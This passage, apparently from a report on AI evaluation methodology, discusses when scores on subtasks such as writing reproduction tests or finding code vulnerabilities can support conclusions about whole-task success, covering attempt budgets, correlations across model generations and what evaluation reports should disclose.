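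Giving a model the correct answer to a subtask can also reveal information beyond that step. For example, a test that reproduces a problem might reveal exactly how the benchmark will grade the repair. Li and colleagues checked for this by replacing the test with a plain description of what the program should do. The benefit fell by only 4%, so most of the benefit probably came from clearer requirements.

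In another experiment, agents gathered the information themselves. One agent had up to 50 steps to gather it, and a second agent, running a weak model, had 70 steps to solve the problem, for the same total of 120 steps allowed to an agent working alone. When the same weak model did both jobs, its success rose by at most 4%. Gains were larger when a stronger model gathered the information, so dividing the work did not by itself account for them.

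Only 20.5% of the tests the agents wrote fully reproduced the problem, and another 55.5% covered only some of the cases. Even so, having the stronger model write the tests and the weaker one solve the problem worked better than using the stronger model alone, so partly correct tests were apparently still useful. A pass-or-fail score on a necessary step can therefore make the whole task look less achievable than it is.

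Testers also need to account for budgets when they compare models over time. In the study by Rodriguez and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash had 30 commands per challenge and solved 1 of the 12 hard challenges. In Google DeepMind's later report, Gemini 3 Pro had at least 10 separate attempts and solved 11 of the 12. The models improved, but these two results don't show how much of the increase came from the extra attempts.

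The last check is to predict new models' results before looking at them. A formula fitted to existing models can match them closely and still fail on the next one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested predictions for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, using older models as a reference. AI judges compared records of questions that the models had answered correctly. The predictions were more accurate than a baseline, so how models pass a test may be informative even when nearly all of them pass. But the study predicted capability in four domains, not success on complete jobs. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) similarly evaluates sets of tests by how well they predict results on more than 100 held-out tasks.

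### Correlation across model generations

Subtask scores and whole-task success can rise together because newer models are better at most things. In one analysis from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a single underlying dimension explained 76% of the variation in benchmark scores. Two tests can therefore correlate strongly across old and new models even if the skill one measures has little to do with the other.

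A company choosing a model usually compares current ones, whose scores are much closer together. Suppose that whole-task success rises in a straight line with the subtask score, with the same amount of scatter everywhere. A correlation of *r* across all models then becomes

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

among the current ones, where *u* is the spread of their subtask scores divided by the spread for all models. If the current models have one-fifth of the full spread, an overall correlation of 0.9 falls to about 0.38.

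The relationship can even reverse within a generation, as in this invented example with three models in each.

| Generation | Subtask scores | Whole-task success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oldest | 20%, 22%, 24% | 6%, 4%, 2% |
| Middle | 50%, 52%, 54% | 26%, 24%, 22% |
| Newest | 80%, 82%, 84% | 46%, 44%, 42% |

The correlation between subtask and whole-task scores is 0.99 across all nine models but −1 within each generation. A buyer who chose the newest-generation model with the highest subtask score would therefore get the worst of that generation's three models on the whole task. Such an exact reversal is unlikely in practice, but AISI found a milder mismatch when GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on separate challenges but fell behind it on a simulated network.

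Testers can look for this problem by calculating the correlation separately for models of similar strength, or by checking whether the subtask score improves a prediction that already uses general ability. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a related comparison for benchmarks of economic work, in which each benchmark's scores were predicted from the others. Several underlying factors predicted the missing scores better than one general index did with linear methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Whether a test appears to add predictive value may therefore depend on the prediction method.

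A stable ranking on a subtask also doesn't show that models would rank the same way on the whole task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that 15 tasks per benchmark produced nearly the same ranking as the full set, with a correlation of 0.932, at an estimated 82% lower cost. But it doesn't claim that the full ranking is valid. A function-level test could likewise rank models in the same order every time, and that order could still be wrong for searching a codebase.

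### Conditions for using a subtask score

The table brings together the conditions that decide how far a subtask score can support a conclusion about the whole task.

| What to check | The score is informative when | The score can mislead when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need for the step | Every route to the goal includes it | Another route avoids it |
| Strength of the test | Several good harnesses and ample attempts give similar results | One weak harness or a small budget causes the failure |
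| Outside help | The test allows the tools and people available in use | A person or tool can do the failed step |
| Remaining steps | The rest of the job is reliable or tested separately | Success on one step stands for the whole chain |
| Supplied information | Users will have the same information | The tester has already done the search |
| Sound code | The false-positive rate is low enough for the real base rate | The test contains mostly flawed code |
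| Memory | The flaws became public after the model's training | The model may have seen the answers |
| Models compared | The score predicts results among models of similar strength | The correlation comes mainly from old and new models together |

A reader can check most of these conditions only if the evaluation report gives enough detail. For a test of vulnerability discovery, it should state:

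- All supplied information, including file names, descriptions of the flaw and hints in the prompt. A reader can then see which parts of the job the tester did.
- How much code the system had to search, in files and lines, and whether it could open other files. "Tested on a real codebase" could describe a search of the entire kernel or a question about one function in it.
- Results on sound code, preferably including repaired versions of the flawed functions and a sample of ordinary ones.
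- The number of attempts, the budget for each, and the success rate of a single attempt as well as the best of several.
- Who or what checked the reports, how many they checked, and how they chose them.
- The total cost, including failed runs and the hours people spent reviewing reports.
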